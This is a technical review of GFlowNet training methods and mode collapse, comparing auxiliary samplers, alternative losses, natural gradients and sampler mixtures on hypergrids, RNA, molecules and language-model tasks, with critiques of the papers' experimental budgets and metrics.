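*Avoid What You Know* (February 2026) argues that a high loss is only an indirect sign of a missed mode, and that an auxiliary sampler guided by the loss can waste samples in regions the main sampler already covers. Its method, Adaptive Complementary Exploration (ACE), trains the auxiliary sampler to avoid those regions and to sample the rest according to reward.

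ACE first checks whether the main sampler covers an object x, meaning that the sampler's implied reward for x is at least α times the true reward. The implied reward is Z_θP(x), where P(x) is the probability that the main sampler produces x. Adding up all the paths to x would take too long, so ACE estimates the implied reward from a single backward path. In the grid experiment α was 0.3, so a mode that receives 40% of its correct flow counts as covered, and only the main sampler's own training can make up the missing 60%.

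Let Q_F and Q_B be the auxiliary sampler's policies and Z_Q its estimate of its own total. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_Q(\tau) = \Big(\log\big(q(\tau) + \mathbb{I}[x \text{ is covered}]\big)\Big)^2, \qquad q(\tau) = \frac{Z_Q\,Q_F(\tau)}{R(x)^{\beta}\,Q_B(\tau \mid x)}.$$

For a neglected object, the loss is the ordinary trajectory balance loss with reward R^β. For a covered object, the loss is (log(q + 1))², which is zero only if q is zero. A perfectly trained auxiliary sampler therefore never produces covered objects and samples neglected ones in proportion to R^β.

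Each iteration draws trajectories from both samplers, and the auxiliary sampler takes random actions 5% of the time. The main sampler trains on both sets with ordinary TB, giving its own trajectories weight w = Z_θ/(Z_θ + Z_Q) and the auxiliary sampler's trajectories weight 1 − w. As the main sampler covers more of the space, Z_Q should shrink and training should become on-policy.

On a 16-by-16 grid with R0 = 0.001, ACE reached the target distribution faster than Adaptive Teachers, Sibling Augmented GFlowNets and TB with 5% random actions. The results appear only as curves of total variation, averaged over three seeds. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) points out that even a uniform policy often finds the modes when the grid's sides are short, so a grid this small is a weak test of exploration.

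Some of the gain may come from the exponent β, which was 0.25 on this grid. A mode there has about 3,000 times the reward of a background cell, but raising both rewards to the power 0.25 reduces the ratio to 7.4. The auxiliary sampler therefore has a much weaker incentive to avoid the trough, whether or not it also avoids covered objects. Training an auxiliary sampler on R^0.25 alone would show how much avoiding covered objects adds.

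The paper also proves that if both samplers have collapsed onto the same modes, the average gradient pushes the auxiliary sampler away from them, but this push can be very weak. Suppose both samplers in the two-mode example almost always produce A, and the auxiliary sampler gives B a probability of 0.000001. By hand calculation, the push away from A gives B's score a gradient of only 0.0000007, while the gradient on log Z_Q is 0.69. The easiest way to reduce the loss is therefore to shrink Z_Q and keep producing A.

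As Z_Q shrinks, w gets close to 1, which also happens when the main sampler has covered everything, so an unsuccessful search can look the same as a completed one.

### What brings the auxiliary sampler to an isolated mode?

The auxiliary sampler learns about the main sampler's loss only from trajectories that one of the two samplers has drawn. At the start of training it is as unlikely as the main sampler to reach a distant mode, so it needs some intermediate signal to guide it there.

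Both methods work best when the cells between two modes provide a usable signal. On the hypergrid, a loss-guided sampler can get this signal from the main sampler's errors in the trough, and ACE can get it through the exponent β.

A Teacher network may also predict where the loss is high. Kim and colleagues argue that this gives it an advantage over replay, because it can generalise to modes that no sampler has visited. On the hypergrid, for example, a Teacher trained on high loss in some corners might predict high loss in the others.

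Generalisation can also keep a mode from being found. Suppose the last missing mode is a single cell surrounded by background reward, as in the sparse landscape. After enough visits to the background, the network may correctly predict the low reward even in cells it has never seen. The loss is then small everywhere except at the missing mode, so nothing leads the auxiliary sampler there. Malek and colleagues consider it a benefit that loss guidance skips unvisited regions that the network already fits. This saves time when unvisited regions follow the pattern the network has learned, but an isolated mode does not follow it.

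A novelty bonus would still favour the unvisited cells, but it would not favour the mode over the others. The sparse landscape with D = 10 and H = 16 has about 1.1 trillion cells. Even 262 million trajectories, each ending in a different cell, would cover only 0.02% of them. No rule for choosing trajectories can reliably find such a mode in that many tries unless the reward has some structure to exploit.

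Kim and colleagues expect that in much larger spaces the Teacher may itself collapse onto some of the modes that the Student misses, and they propose using several Teachers.

### Equal rewards, unequal computation

An auxiliary sampler draws its own trajectories, so a fair comparison must count their reward evaluations towards the method's total. Kim and colleagues allowed every method 96,000 reward evaluations, or 384,000 on the four-dimensional grid with H = 32. Replay made twice as many updates with the same number of evaluations because it reused stored rewards.

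The ACE experiments halved the batch size for ACE and Sibling Augmented GFlowNets because both draw from two samplers in every iteration. Adaptive Teachers kept the full batch because it draws from only one sampler at a time. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) likewise gave ACE 64 samples per model and other methods 128.

The budget is less clear for Loss-Guided GFlowNets. Malek and colleagues do not say whether they reduced the batch sizes when they added the auxiliary sampler. Their table captions give a budget of 10,000 trajectories, but their curves run to 10,000 iterations, each of which normally uses many trajectories. If both samplers drew full batches, the loss-guided method had twice as many reward evaluations as on-policy TB. That would probably not change the main result, since on-policy TB had settled in one corner with almost no variation between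 seeds, but it could affect small differences in speed.

Comparing methods after an equal number of reward evaluations also doesn't count the computation for the second network, which needs its own policy evaluations and updates. In a drug search with a slow simulation as the reward, this extra computation may be negligible. On a hypergrid, the reward is a short formula and network evaluations take most of the time, so a fair test would also compare the methods after equal running time.

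da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou (2026), in *Particle GFlowNets*, measured this trade-off from the opposite direction. Their method spends less computation on each sample. It keeps a set of finished objects, removes one component from each and lets the policy add another, so the number of network evaluations per update does not grow with the length of a trajectory. It trains with detailed balance and restarts the set from fresh samples when the objects become too similar over time. It beat a standard GFlowNet by the widest margin when trajectories were long and rewards cheap, and its advantage shrank as the rewards became more expensive to compute.

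## Remedies that change the loss or use several samplers

A new loss changes what a sampler learns from the trajectories it already draws, which on grids mostly improves how accurately it weights the modes it reaches. Training several samplers together can also widen the search. In a ten-dimensional test with trajectory balance (TB), samplers that divided the grid among themselves usually found more modes than the same number of independent samplers, but most of that advantage disappeared with subtrajectory balance.

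### Subtrajectory balance

TB compares the forward and backward flow of a whole path, and detailed balance (DB) does the same for a single step. Subtrajectory balance (SubTB), which Kanika Madan and colleagues introduced in 2022 in *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes*, uses every piece of the path. For the piece from s_i to s_j, the log-ratio is

$$\delta_{i:j} = \log F_\theta(s_i) + \sum_{t=i+1}^{j} \log P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) - \log F_\theta(s_j) - \sum_{t=i+1}^{j} \log P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t),$$

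with R(x) in place of the flow at a finished object. The loss is a weighted average of the squares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SubTB}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \lambda^{j-i}\,\delta_{i:j}^2}{\sum_{i<j} \lambda^{j-i}}.$$

The parameter λ sets how much long pieces count relative to short ones. As λ approaches zero, only single steps count, and the loss becomes the average DB loss. As λ goes to infinity, only the whole path counts, and the loss becomes TB with F(s₀) as the estimate of Z. At λ = 1, all pieces count equally.

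The log-ratio of a piece is the sum of the DB log-ratios of its steps. A trajectory with 30 steps has 465 pieces, but the network evaluates each state only once.

A common choice is λ = 0.9. For a 30-step trajectory, by hand calculation, this puts 80% of the weight on pieces of ten steps or fewer and 0.02% on the whole trajectory. SubTB with this setting is therefore much closer to DB than to TB.

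*Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* describes choosing λ as a trade-off between bias and variance. The 2-by-2 grid shows both when we introduce one error at a time into the exact solution. In the first case, the builder stops at (1,0) with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2. In the second, both policies are right but the network estimates the flow through (1,0) as 8 instead of 4. The next table, calculated by hand, gives the push on the first step when the trajectory stops at (1,0). The push is the weighted sum of the log-ratios of all pieces that contain the step. It should be zero, since the first step already has the right probability.

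| Error | DB | SubTB, λ = 0.9 | TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping probability too low | 0 | −0.22 | −0.69 |
| Flow estimate too high | −0.35 | −0.24 | 0 |

TB's push has the opposite sign on trajectories that continue to (1,1), so its error is variance that partly cancels over many samples. DB's push is biased because it stays the same on every visit until the network corrects its flow estimate. SubTB has some variance and some bias.

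The weighting may also help explain why SubTB kept nearly all the modes on the large grids where TB collapsed. One hypothesis was that when a trajectory ends in the trough, TB lowers the probability of every step that led there. If only the last step of a 25-step trajectory is out of balance, TB pushes all 25 steps equally hard. SubTB with λ = 0.9 pushes the first step less than 1% as hard as the last, so the sampler can learn not to stop in the trough without learning to stay out of it.

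### Guided trajectory balance

Max Shen and colleagues proposed guided trajectory balance in 2023. It changes how an object's reward is divided among the paths that lead to it. A guide p(τ | x), chosen by the researcher, replaces the product of backward probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{guided}(\tau) = \left(\log\frac{Z_\theta \prod_t P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1})}{R(x)\,p(\tau \mid x)}\right)^2.$$

The guide's probabilities for all paths to x sum to 1, so a loss of zero still gives the right sampler, by the same argument as for TB. But the loss cannot reach zero if the guide weights combinations of steps in a way that no forward policy can reproduce. This can happen because the policy depends only on the current state, not on how the builder reached it.

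Shen and colleagues designed the guide for molecules and biological sequences. It favours paths through partial objects that also occur in other high-reward objects, so the policy learns to build shared pieces early. This can make new objects that contain those pieces easier to reach, but it doesn't help with a mode that shares nothing with the known ones.

### Evaluating the policy from partial episodes

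The on-policy TB gradient is the gradient of the reverse KL divergence, so one can also minimise that divergence directly. Policy-based methods do this with two networks. One is the forward policy. The other, the evaluator V, estimates how well the policy does from each state onward. For a fixed policy, its correct value is

$$V(s) = \log F^*(s) - \text{KL}\big(P_F \text{ from } s \,\|\, P_B \text{ from } s\big),$$

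where F* is the exact flow and the divergence compares the policy's continuations from s with the correct ones. At the start, this is log Z minus the divergence of the whole sampler, the value at which TB's own log Z settles.

The 2026 method trains V with the SubTB loss, using V(s) in place of log F(s). In each round:

1. Draw a batch of trajectories from the forward policy.
2. Update V on all their pieces while the forward policy stays fixed.
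3. Use V to estimate the gradient of the divergence, and update the forward policy.

Earlier policy-based methods trained V only on the part of a trajectory that follows a state. The new loss also uses the parts that lead up to the state, and can train P_B at the same time as V.

Its developers tested it on grids of 256 by 256, 128 by 128 and 64 by 64 by 64 cells, with R0 = 0.01 and five seeds. Each run had 2,000 updates of 128 trajectories, and they computed the sampler's distribution exactly. On the 256-by-256 grid, the new evaluator made training faster and steadier than the older one, though the two ended at similar errors and both beat SubTB. On the 128-by-128 grid, all these methods ended at similar errors, but SubTB took longer. On the three-dimensional grid, both policy-based methods beat SubTB and performed about equally. The new method with a trained P_B did best overall.

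SubTB may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. Its training policy began with purely random actions, and their share shrank by 1% at a time. If it shrank at every update, 10% of the actions were still random after 229 updates. On the 256-by-256 grid, the next plateau begins 192 steps from the start. By hand calculation, random stops alone would end 99.8% of trajectories before they reached that plateau at that 10% share.

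A better evaluator does not reveal a missing mode. In the two-mode example, where the sampler gives B a probability of 0.000001, the correct V at the start is ln 2 − 0.69, or almost exactly 0. V would be the same if B did not exist and the sampler were perfect.

### Reference flow

Lei and colleagues changed the TB loss to prevent the spikes that occur when a sampler first meets a new mode. They add an amount r(τ), the reference flow, to both sides of the ratio:

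$$\mathcal{L}_{ref}(\tau) = \left(\log\frac{Z_\theta P_F(\tau) + r(\tau)}{R(x)P_B(\tau \mid x) + r(\tau)}\right)^2.$$

Adding the same amount to two numbers brings their ratio closer to 1. The small constant in the original flow-matching loss does this with a fixed amount. Here the program chooses the smallest r that keeps the log-ratio between −c and c. For a trajectory with too little flow, this is

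$$r(\tau) = \frac{R(x)P_B(\tau \mid x) - e^{c} Z_\theta P_F(\tau)}{e^{c} - 1}.$$

If the log-ratio is already within the limits, r is zero and the loss is ordinary TB.

The cost is accuracy, because the sampler now fits a slightly altered target. If Δ is the total reference flow over all trajectories and every capped log-ratio is at most c in size, Lei and colleagues prove that

$$\text{TV} \le (1 - e^{-2c})\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{Z}\right).$$

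With c = 0.1 and a reference flow that totals a tenth of Z, the bound on total variation (TV) rises from 0.18 to 0.20.

The cap also affects how fast the sampler learns a new mode. In the two-mode example with c = 1, the reference flow for B is 0.58, and the loss on B falls from 191 to 1. But the slope of the loss with respect to log P_F now contains the factor

$$\frac{Z_\theta P_F(\tau)}{Z_\theta P_F(\tau) + r(\tau)},$$

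which is about 0.0000017 for B. By hand calculation, the push that would raise B's probability becomes eight million times weaker. The cap protects the modes the sampler already fits by almost ignoring the new one.

Lei and colleagues avoid this by letting c grow. After each batch, c moves 5% of the way towards the largest log-ratio in the batch. If B were in every batch and c started at zero, the push on B would return to half its ordinary strength after about 60 updates. If B appeared only once in a thousand batches, c would shrink again between appearances, so the method depends on regularly sampling trajectories to the new mode.

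On the grids, that supply comes from the true distribution, which provides half of each batch of 32 trajectories.

With this help, the L1 errors were 0.276 at H = 16 and 0.663 at H = 32. Unmodified DB and SubTB did about as well without any samples from the true distribution, and most of each error is sampling noise. Adaptive Teachers had errors of 0.295 and 0.747. A version of DB that weights the steps of a trajectory differently had errors of 1.883 and 1.926, about the same as a sampler confined to one corner would have.

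These results test whether a sampler learns modes that it is shown, not whether reference flow helps to find them, because the training data already contained every mode. In one variant, c followed the median log-ratio of the batch instead of the largest. Its errors were 1.885 and 1.875, so it had collapsed onto one corner even though half its data came from the true distribution. This is probably because about 17 of the 32 trajectories in a collapsed sampler's batch have a small loss (its own 16 and about one of the others). The median then stays low, and the cap suppresses the push towards the missing corners. A run of plain TB with the same data would show whether reference flow adds anything on these grids, but Lei and colleagues do not report one.

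### Natural gradients

An ordinary gradient step limits how far the parameters move. A natural-gradient step limits how far the sampler's distribution moves, measured by KL divergence. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets*, from August 2026, applies this idea to the forward policy. If g is the TB gradient and η the learning rate, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\mathcal{F} + \kappa I)^{-1} g.$$

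The Fisher matrix 𝓕 measures how strongly each parameter change alters the probabilities of trajectories. The small number κ, called damping, keeps the inverse from becoming too large. If each state has its own action scores, 𝓕 splits into one block per state:

$$\mathcal{F}_s = d(s)\,\big(\text{diag}(\pi_s) - \pi_s \pi_s^{\top}\big),$$

where π_s lists the action probabilities in s and d(s) is the expected number of visits. Inverting the block enlarges the updates for rare states and rare actions.

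This removes the plateau in the two-mode example, at least on average. The factor p(1 − p) shrank the gradient when B had a tiny probability p, but the Fisher matrix contains the same factor, so the two cancel. If the average update could be computed exactly and without damping, the sampler would recover B in about 20 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, compared with 200,000 for plain gradient descent.

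With sampled trajectories, natural-gradient updates barely raise B's odds unless the batch includes B, which happens about once in a thousand updates with batches of 1,024. When B does appear, an update that estimates the Fisher matrix from the same batch multiplies B's odds by about 16, while plain gradient descent would raise them by about half a percent.

The first grid tests used separate parameters for each state, R0 = 0.001 and five seeds. On the 8-by-8 grid, the natural gradient reduced the TB loss and the total variation faster than both plain gradient descent and Adaptive Complementary Exploration (ACE), which steers an auxiliary sampler away from covered objects.

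The 16-by-16 grid tested weighting more than finding modes. The paper's reward formula leaves out the outermost cells, so the 8-by-8 grid has only two reward levels, and four good cells hold 99% of the target. By hand calculation, the larger grid has four peak cells with 38% of the target, 32 plateau cells with 61%, and a background with 1%. A correct sampler has to visit each peak cell five times as often as each plateau cell. Plain gradient descent left too much probability between the modes. ACE and two versions with an approximate Fisher matrix reproduced the three levels closely, but the version with the exact matrix did not fully reproduce them. The paper suggests that the approximations may have a regularising effect, but this is untested.

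A third test used a neural network on the deceptive grid, with sides of 128 and 256. The natural-gradient methods, which don't use a second sampler, found about as many modes as Adaptive Teachers. The count includes modes found at any time in training, so it doesn't show how well the final policies weight them.

Another test used a target of three concentric rings on a 17-by-17 grid. Natural-gradient methods covered 24 or 25 of the 36 mode cells, compared with 16 for plain TB and ACE. A cell counted as covered if it received at least 10% of its correct probability. According to the paper, the narrow gaps between the rings favour its own method, while ACE is meant for wide gaps.

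Part of the gain may come from taking smaller steps. When the researchers learned the structure of a protein-signalling network from real data, their method reduced the loss faster than the Adam optimiser but no faster than a version of Adam that also limits the change in the distribution. The natural gradient also needs to be approximated for large networks, because the number of entries in a full Fisher matrix is the square of the number of parameters.

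### Boosted and evolution-guided GFlowNets

With several samplers, a mode is lost only if all of them miss it. But samplers trained separately on the same reward tend to miss the same modes, so methods that use several samplers need a way to make them differ.

Boosted GFlowNets, which Pedro Dall'Antonia and colleagues introduced in November 2025, train samplers one after another, each on the reward that the earlier ones have left uncovered. Suppose the first sampler in the two-mode example has collapsed onto A. It accounts for 0.999999 of A's reward and 0.000001 of B's, so almost all the remaining reward is B's. A new sampler that starts by choosing each object half the time learns B almost at once.

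A hypergrid is harder because every new sampler starts in the same corner. Removing the reward already covered there reduces the incentive to stay, but it does not help the sampler find a path across the trough. *Mixture of GFlowNets* also raises the practical objection that the samplers must be trained one after another, so extra machines cannot shorten the training.

Evolution-guided GFlowNets, introduced by Zarif Ikram and colleagues, use a population of policies to supply data to a single sampler. An evolutionary algorithm selects the policies that reach high rewards, combines their weights and adds random changes. The population's best trajectories go into a replay buffer. Only the sampler trains by gradient descent, partly on trajectories from that buffer.

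### A mixture that divides the space

*Mixture of GFlowNets* (October 2026) describes a method that trains K samplers in parallel and uses a classifier to divide the objects among them. For each object x, the classifier gives K positive numbers f₁(x), …, f_K(x) that sum to 1. Sampler k trains on the reward R(x)f_k(x), so it gets little reward for objects that the classifier assigns to others. To draw from the trained mixture, one picks sampler k with probability proportional to its learned partition function Z_k, then draws an object from that sampler.

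If every sampler has learned its own target exactly, sampler k produces x with probability f_k(x)R(x)/Z_k. Write S for the total Z₁ + … + Z_K. The mixture then samples in proportion to R:

$$p(x) = \frac{Z_1}{S}\cdot\frac{f_1(x)\,R(x)}{Z_1} + \dots + \frac{Z_K}{S}\cdot\frac{f_K(x)\,R(x)}{Z_K}$$
$$\phantom{p(x)} = \frac{R(x)}{S}\,\big(f_1(x) + \dots + f_K(x)\big) = \frac{R(x)}{S},$$
$$S = \sum_{x'} \big(f_1(x') + \dots + f_K(x')\big)\,R(x') = \sum_{x'} R(x') = Z.$$

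The proof holds for any classifier, so a poor division of the space does no harm by itself. But if a sampler never finds a mode assigned to it, its learned Z_k leaves out that mode's reward, and the mixture misses the mode too.

The classifier trains alongside the samplers. It learns to predict which sampler produced an object, using samples labeled with their sampler's number. At first it gives every sampler nearly the same share of the reward. Small random differences then grow, because a sampler that produces more samples in a region gets a larger share of the reward there. The paper reports that the division settles within a few thousand updates. The classifier gets no labels in regions that no sampler visits, so it can only extrapolate the division there.

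A sampler may rarely visit the region it has been assigned. In the version with exchange, samplers therefore pass trajectories to one another:

1. Each sampler draws 1,024 trajectories.
2. The classifier names the sampler with the largest share f_k(x) for each finished object.
3. Each sampler sends away up to 128 of the trajectories that belong elsewhere, starting with those for which its own share is smallest.
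4. The receiving samplers train on them with their own rewards.

Like other off-policy training with TB, the exchange needs no importance weights.

The researchers tested the proof's conclusion with four trained samplers on a ten-dimensional grid with H = 7 and 1,024 modes, drawing a million samples from each. Every sampler covered only some of the modes, but the mixture covered them almost evenly, with a KL divergence of 0.00015 from the target. By hand calculation, sampling noise in four million draws would give about 0.00013, so very little error remains. The mixture puts 99.31% of its probability outside the modes, compared with a correct 99.26%. The paper states that these figures match within sampling noise, but the difference leaves the modes with about 7% too little probability, which is several times the expected noise. The researchers also did not check how the mixture distributes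 the 99% outside the modes.

### More samplers, the same number of trajectories

The main experiments used ten-dimensional grids with six reward landscapes and 2 to 64 samplers, each with four seeds. The samplers in each run drew 262 million trajectories in total, and the score was the number of distinct modes they found collectively. The experiments compared the mixture with independent samplers, evolution-guided training, and data-parallel training, in which all machines average their gradients and so train a single policy on a larger batch.

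The mixture generally found more modes as the number of samplers grew, and exchange usually increased the number further. Independent and data-parallel training tended to find fewer. The gap was widest on the bitwise XOR and conditional multiscale landscapes, where those two methods lost up to 90% of their modes while the mixture with exchange kept its coverage. The methods ranked in the same order with and without a replay buffer.

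Part of the decline comes from the fixed budget, which allows each sampler 128,000 updates when there are two but only 4,000 when there are 64. This reduction affects the mixture less. The researchers left a single sampler out of the final comparison because it ran for only half the total budget, so the results do not show whether 64 samplers find more modes than one trained on all 262 million trajectories.

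Adding samplers did not help any method on the sparse landscape, because dividing the space among them does not make it easier to reach a mode in the first place. Evolution-guided training did best with few samplers. It was the only method to find every mode, which it did with up to eight samplers, and it also led on the original landscape with two. Its results then worsened quickly as the population grew, because its single trained sampler received fewer updates. The random weight changes were also so large that 1,024 samples from a changed policy contained only two distinct objects.

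That success may come from the replay buffer rather than from evolution. The trained sampler also had a buffer of the 1,000 highest-reward objects, whereas the other methods used ordinary replay. Every coordinate of a sparse mode is either 1 or 14, so a network trained repeatedly on the modes it has found might generalize to the rest. Training a single sampler with the same buffer but no population would separate the two effects.

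### Other losses and a plant-breeding task

Most of the mixture's advantage depended on TB. The researchers repeated the tests without replay on three landscapes, using SubTB with λ = 0.9 and then DB. With SubTB on the XOR landscape, two independent samplers found 91 million modes and 64 still found 82 million. With 64 samplers, all the methods were within 7% of one another. The mixture was clearly better only on the original landscape with 16 samplers, where it found 100 modes, compared with 34 for data-parallel training and 17 for independent samplers.

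With DB and 64 samplers, the mixture found slightly more modes on XOR (65 million) than data-parallel training (62 million) or independent samplers (60 million). It had no consistent advantage on the other two landscapes. Exchange made the results worse. On the original landscape with up to 16 samplers, it found 17 to 51 modes, while the other methods found 95 to 229. The paper concludes that the gains with TB depend on how much the competing methods deteriorate as samplers are added.

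The last test was a plant-breeding task. A genotype has 20 positions in ten pairs, and each position may carry a gene variant. A pair meets its goal if exactly one of its positions carries the variant, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 genotypes meet all ten goals. The reward rises with the number of goals met and falls if the combination is hard to breed, judged by a genetic map of wheat. With 64 samplers, the mixture with exchange found 39% of the 1,024 genotypes that meet all ten goals, independent samplers found 31% and data-parallel training found 20%. Without exchange, the mixture only matched the independent samplers.

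The researchers chose this task to represent searches in which each evaluation is expensive, but it has only 2²⁰ (about a million) genotypes. Scoring each one once would find all 1,024 optima with 0.4% as many evaluations as the 262 million trajectories required. The optima also have unequal rewards, because the breeding penalty differs between positions. A correct sampler would produce some of them far less often than others, so the percentages measure how widely the samplers searched, not how accurately they sampled.

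## Whether the grid results carry over to molecules, sequences and language models

On a hypergrid, a computer can list every cell and show exactly which corners a sampler has missed, but the drug-design task has 10^16 molecules, too many to list. Researchers there have to decide what counts as a mode, usually with a reward threshold and a rule for treating similar molecules as one, and then estimate coverage from samples. This makes it much harder to tell whether a sampler has collapsed.

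### Early results on molecules, bit strings and peptides

In 2021, Bengio and colleagues counted a molecule as good if its predicted binding score was above 8. Only 233 of the 300,000 molecules used to fit the reward model passed that threshold. The researchers grouped good molecules by scaffold, the rings and linkers left after removing the side chains. The GFlowNet, trained with flow matching (FM), found more than 1,500 scaffolds, while MARS, an MCMC method for molecules, found fewer than 100.

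This was strong evidence of a wide search, but finding many distinct good objects doesn't show that a sampler draws them in proportion to reward. Suppose 10,000 equally good objects hold 1% of the total reward. A perfect sampler that draws 100,000 objects gets about 1,000 good ones, of which about 950 are distinct. A sampler that draws only from half of the good objects finds all 5,000 of them in the same number of draws. It finds about five times as many distinct good objects, even though it misses half the modes and samples the other half 200 times too often.

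One can test whether a sampler draws in proportion to reward by checking known objects, without listing every possible one. If the sampler is correct, log R(x) and the log-probability that it produces x differ by the same constant, log Z, for every x. In 2022, Whitammer and colleagues found a significantly higher correlation between the two on held-out molecules for trajectory balance than for flow matching or detailed balance. However, a sampler that draws in proportion to R² would also have a perfect correlation, and the measure can't detect a missing mode unless the held-out set contains objects from it.

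Planted modes avoid that last problem. In a second test, Whitammer and colleagues hid 60 target strings among the 2^120 strings of 120 bits. They built each target from 15 blocks, chosen from five eight-bit patterns, so a network could learn what targets look like. If d is the number of edits that separates a string from the nearest target, the reward is

$$R(x) = \exp\left(1 - \frac{d}{120}\right),$$

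and the samplers trained on its cube. A target counted as found when a sampler produced a string within 28 edits of it.

When the builder added one bit at a time, TB found more targets than the other methods and found them faster. It also had the highest rank correlation between probability and reward at all six word lengths tested, from 1 to 10 bits per step. FM, which is identical to DB here, did worse when trajectories were long. So a 120-step trajectory alone does not make TB fail. But every string has the same length, so the builder never has to choose when to stop, which may have been part of TB's difficulty on the hypergrid.

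The number of targets found is weak evidence about proportional sampling in this test, because the reward is so flat. A target has at most 20 times the training reward of any other string, by hand calculation. There are about 10^36 strings, so a perfectly proportional sampler would almost never produce an exact target. It is unclear for how many targets it would produce a string within 28 edits.

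In the third 2022 test, the task was to generate antimicrobial peptides, short proteins that kill microbes, with a classifier's estimate as the reward. Each method generated 2,048 sequences, and the score covered only the best 100. Those from trajectory balance (TB) had a mean reward of 0.85 and differed from one another by 18 edits on average, compared with 0.78 and 13 for flow matching (FM). Scoring only the best sequences is useful to a chemist, but it ignores 95% of the samples. The edit distance also favours long sequences, so it can be misleading, as a later peptide test showed.

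### RNA: forgotten modes or too few samples?

The RNA task in the 2026 study by Lei and colleagues lies between the grids and the drug search. Each sequence has 14 letters, so there are 4^14, or 268,435,456, possible sequences. The reward is a model's estimate of how strongly the sequence binds to a human protein, raised to the power 20. The modes are the 8,967 sequences that remain after near-duplicates are filtered out of the top 0.01%, or about 26,800 sequences.

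Each method trained for 50,000 updates with 32 trajectories per update. Lei and colleagues counted the modes met during training and then the modes among 100,000 samples from the final policy. The figures are means over five seeds:

| Method | Modes met in training | Modes in 100,000 final samples |
|---|---|---|
| TB | 3,206 | 592 |
| DB | 1,990 | 499 |
| FM | 2,807 | 554 |
| Subtrajectory balance (SubTB) | 3,357 | 620 |
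| Adaptive Teachers | 5,397 | 605 |
| Reference flow | 3,483 | 704 |

It is tempting to conclude that TB forgot more than 2,600 modes. But training involved up to 1.6 million trajectories, 16 times as many as the final test. If a fixed policy covers M modes equally and gives them a total probability p, the expected number of distinct modes in n draws is about

$$M\left(1 - e^{-np/M}\right).$$

The next table applies this formula to three imaginary policies. All three would show 592 modes in 100,000 draws.

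| Modes the policy covers | Draws that land on a mode, of 100,000 | Distinct modes in 1.6 million draws |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2,590 | 600 |
| 3,206 | 654 | 3,080 |
| 8,967 | 612 | 5,960 |

The first policy would no longer generate most of the modes that TB found during training. The second can still generate all of them and reproduces both of TB's published counts almost exactly, so sample size alone could explain the whole gap. The counts do not prove that it does, because real modes have unequal probabilities and TB's policy changed throughout training.

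Counting repeats among the draws that land on a mode would help to separate the cases. The first policy would produce about 2,000 repeats, the second about 60 and the third about 20. Computing the final policy's probability for each of the 8,967 modes would be better still. If the policy can add letters at only one end, each sequence has a single path and the calculation takes seconds. If it can add them at either end, each sequence has at most 8,192 paths to sum.

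The small final sample also hides differences between methods. If two policies each put a total probability of 0.65% on modes, but one covers 3,206 modes and the other 5,397, they would show 588 and 612 modes in the final test. Adaptive Teachers may therefore have produced a much better sampler than TB without a clear difference in the test results. Reference flow's 704 modes could simply mean that it puts more probability on modes, about 0.8% in total. Lei and colleagues do not report the modes' correct share of the reward, so it is unclear whether 0.8% is closer to it than 0.65%. They could calculate that share with one more sum, because finding the top 0.01% already requires a score for every sequence.

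The ranking from the large grids does not hold on RNA, where DB came last in both columns. Lei and colleagues attribute this to slow learning. A reweighted version of DB that had collapsed on the grids found 2,505 RNA modes during training, more than ordinary DB. SubTB did well on both the grids and RNA, though its lead over TB on RNA is within the variation between seeds.

As on the grids, TB's loss can fall even while it misses modes. In longer runs of 300,000 updates, TB did well early and then found fewer and fewer new modes as its loss kept falling. Some slowing is normal, since the remaining modes are harder to find. But a combination of reference flow and Adaptive Teachers reached 8,858 of the 8,967 modes with 14.4 million trajectories, so many modes could still be found. Late in training, reference flow alone had a higher loss than TB because it kept finding new modes, so choosing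 between the two by loss would have favored the method that was exploring less.

### Trajectory balance for language models

A language model writes text from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This is the tree case of TB, so the loss depends only on the reward, log Z and the model's token probabilities, with stopping counted as one more token.

The reward usually includes a second language model, a frozen copy that keeps the text fluent. Wang, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, use

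$$\log R(x) = \kappa \log P_{\text{ref}}(x) + \lambda S(x),$$

where P_ref is the frozen model's probability of the text and S is the task score. They typically set κ to 1 and λ to 50. The correct sampler then writes like the frozen model, except that an increase of 0.1 in the score makes a text e⁵, or about 150, times as likely.

TB can learn from trajectories from any source, which is useful for language models because generating text takes so much computation. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025), some machines continuously generate answers and put them in a shared buffer, while another trains on answers chosen from the buffer for their reward or recency, so it does not have to wait for fresh samples from the latest policy. The paper reports training at least four times faster, and better performance than strong baselines, on mathematical reasoning, matching human preferences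 and finding prompts that make a model misbehave. It also attributes more diverse answers to large-scale off-policy sampling. Speed and task performance do not show whether the model samples each good answer in proportion to its reward. Testing that requires a task with a known set of answers.

### Collapse onto a few openings

Wang and colleagues built such a task. The model, Llama-3.2-1B, writes an arithmetic expression of three to nine tokens, and an answer is correct if the expression equals 24. A computer can list every correct answer. The researchers compared TB with SubTB and with their own loss, RapTB, under four replay schemes, and drew 6,400 samples from each trained model. The table gives the number of distinct correct answers, with the percentage of all samples that were correct in brackets:

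| Replay | TB | SubTB | RapTB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer of highest-reward answers | 5 (100%) | 325 (23%) | 247 (99%) |
| Training batches weighted towards high rewards | 104 (99.9%) | 292 (31%) | 129 (99%) |
| Buffer chosen for reward, variety and length | 642 (99.6%) | 331 (6%) | 1,337 (99%) |
| Samples from the full list of correct answers | 5,198 (92%) | 36 (0.6%) | 5,221 (95%) |

In the first row, TB produced about 6,400 correct answers, but only five of them were distinct. A user who checked only accuracy would have thought the model was perfect. Unlike the RNA result, this lack of variety cannot be due to a small sample.

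Replay matters far more than the choice between TB and RapTB. The method in the last row is impractical because it requires the answers in advance, but it shows that the model can represent a wide spread of answers and that TB can train it to do so. Auxiliary samplers also stopped TB's collapse on the large grids by supplying different trajectories.

Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to shared openings. A few high-reward texts dominate the updates, and each update raises the probability of their first tokens. The model then generates more texts with the same openings, some of which enter the buffer, and other openings get less and less training. A similar feedback loop can trap a sampler in one corner of a grid.

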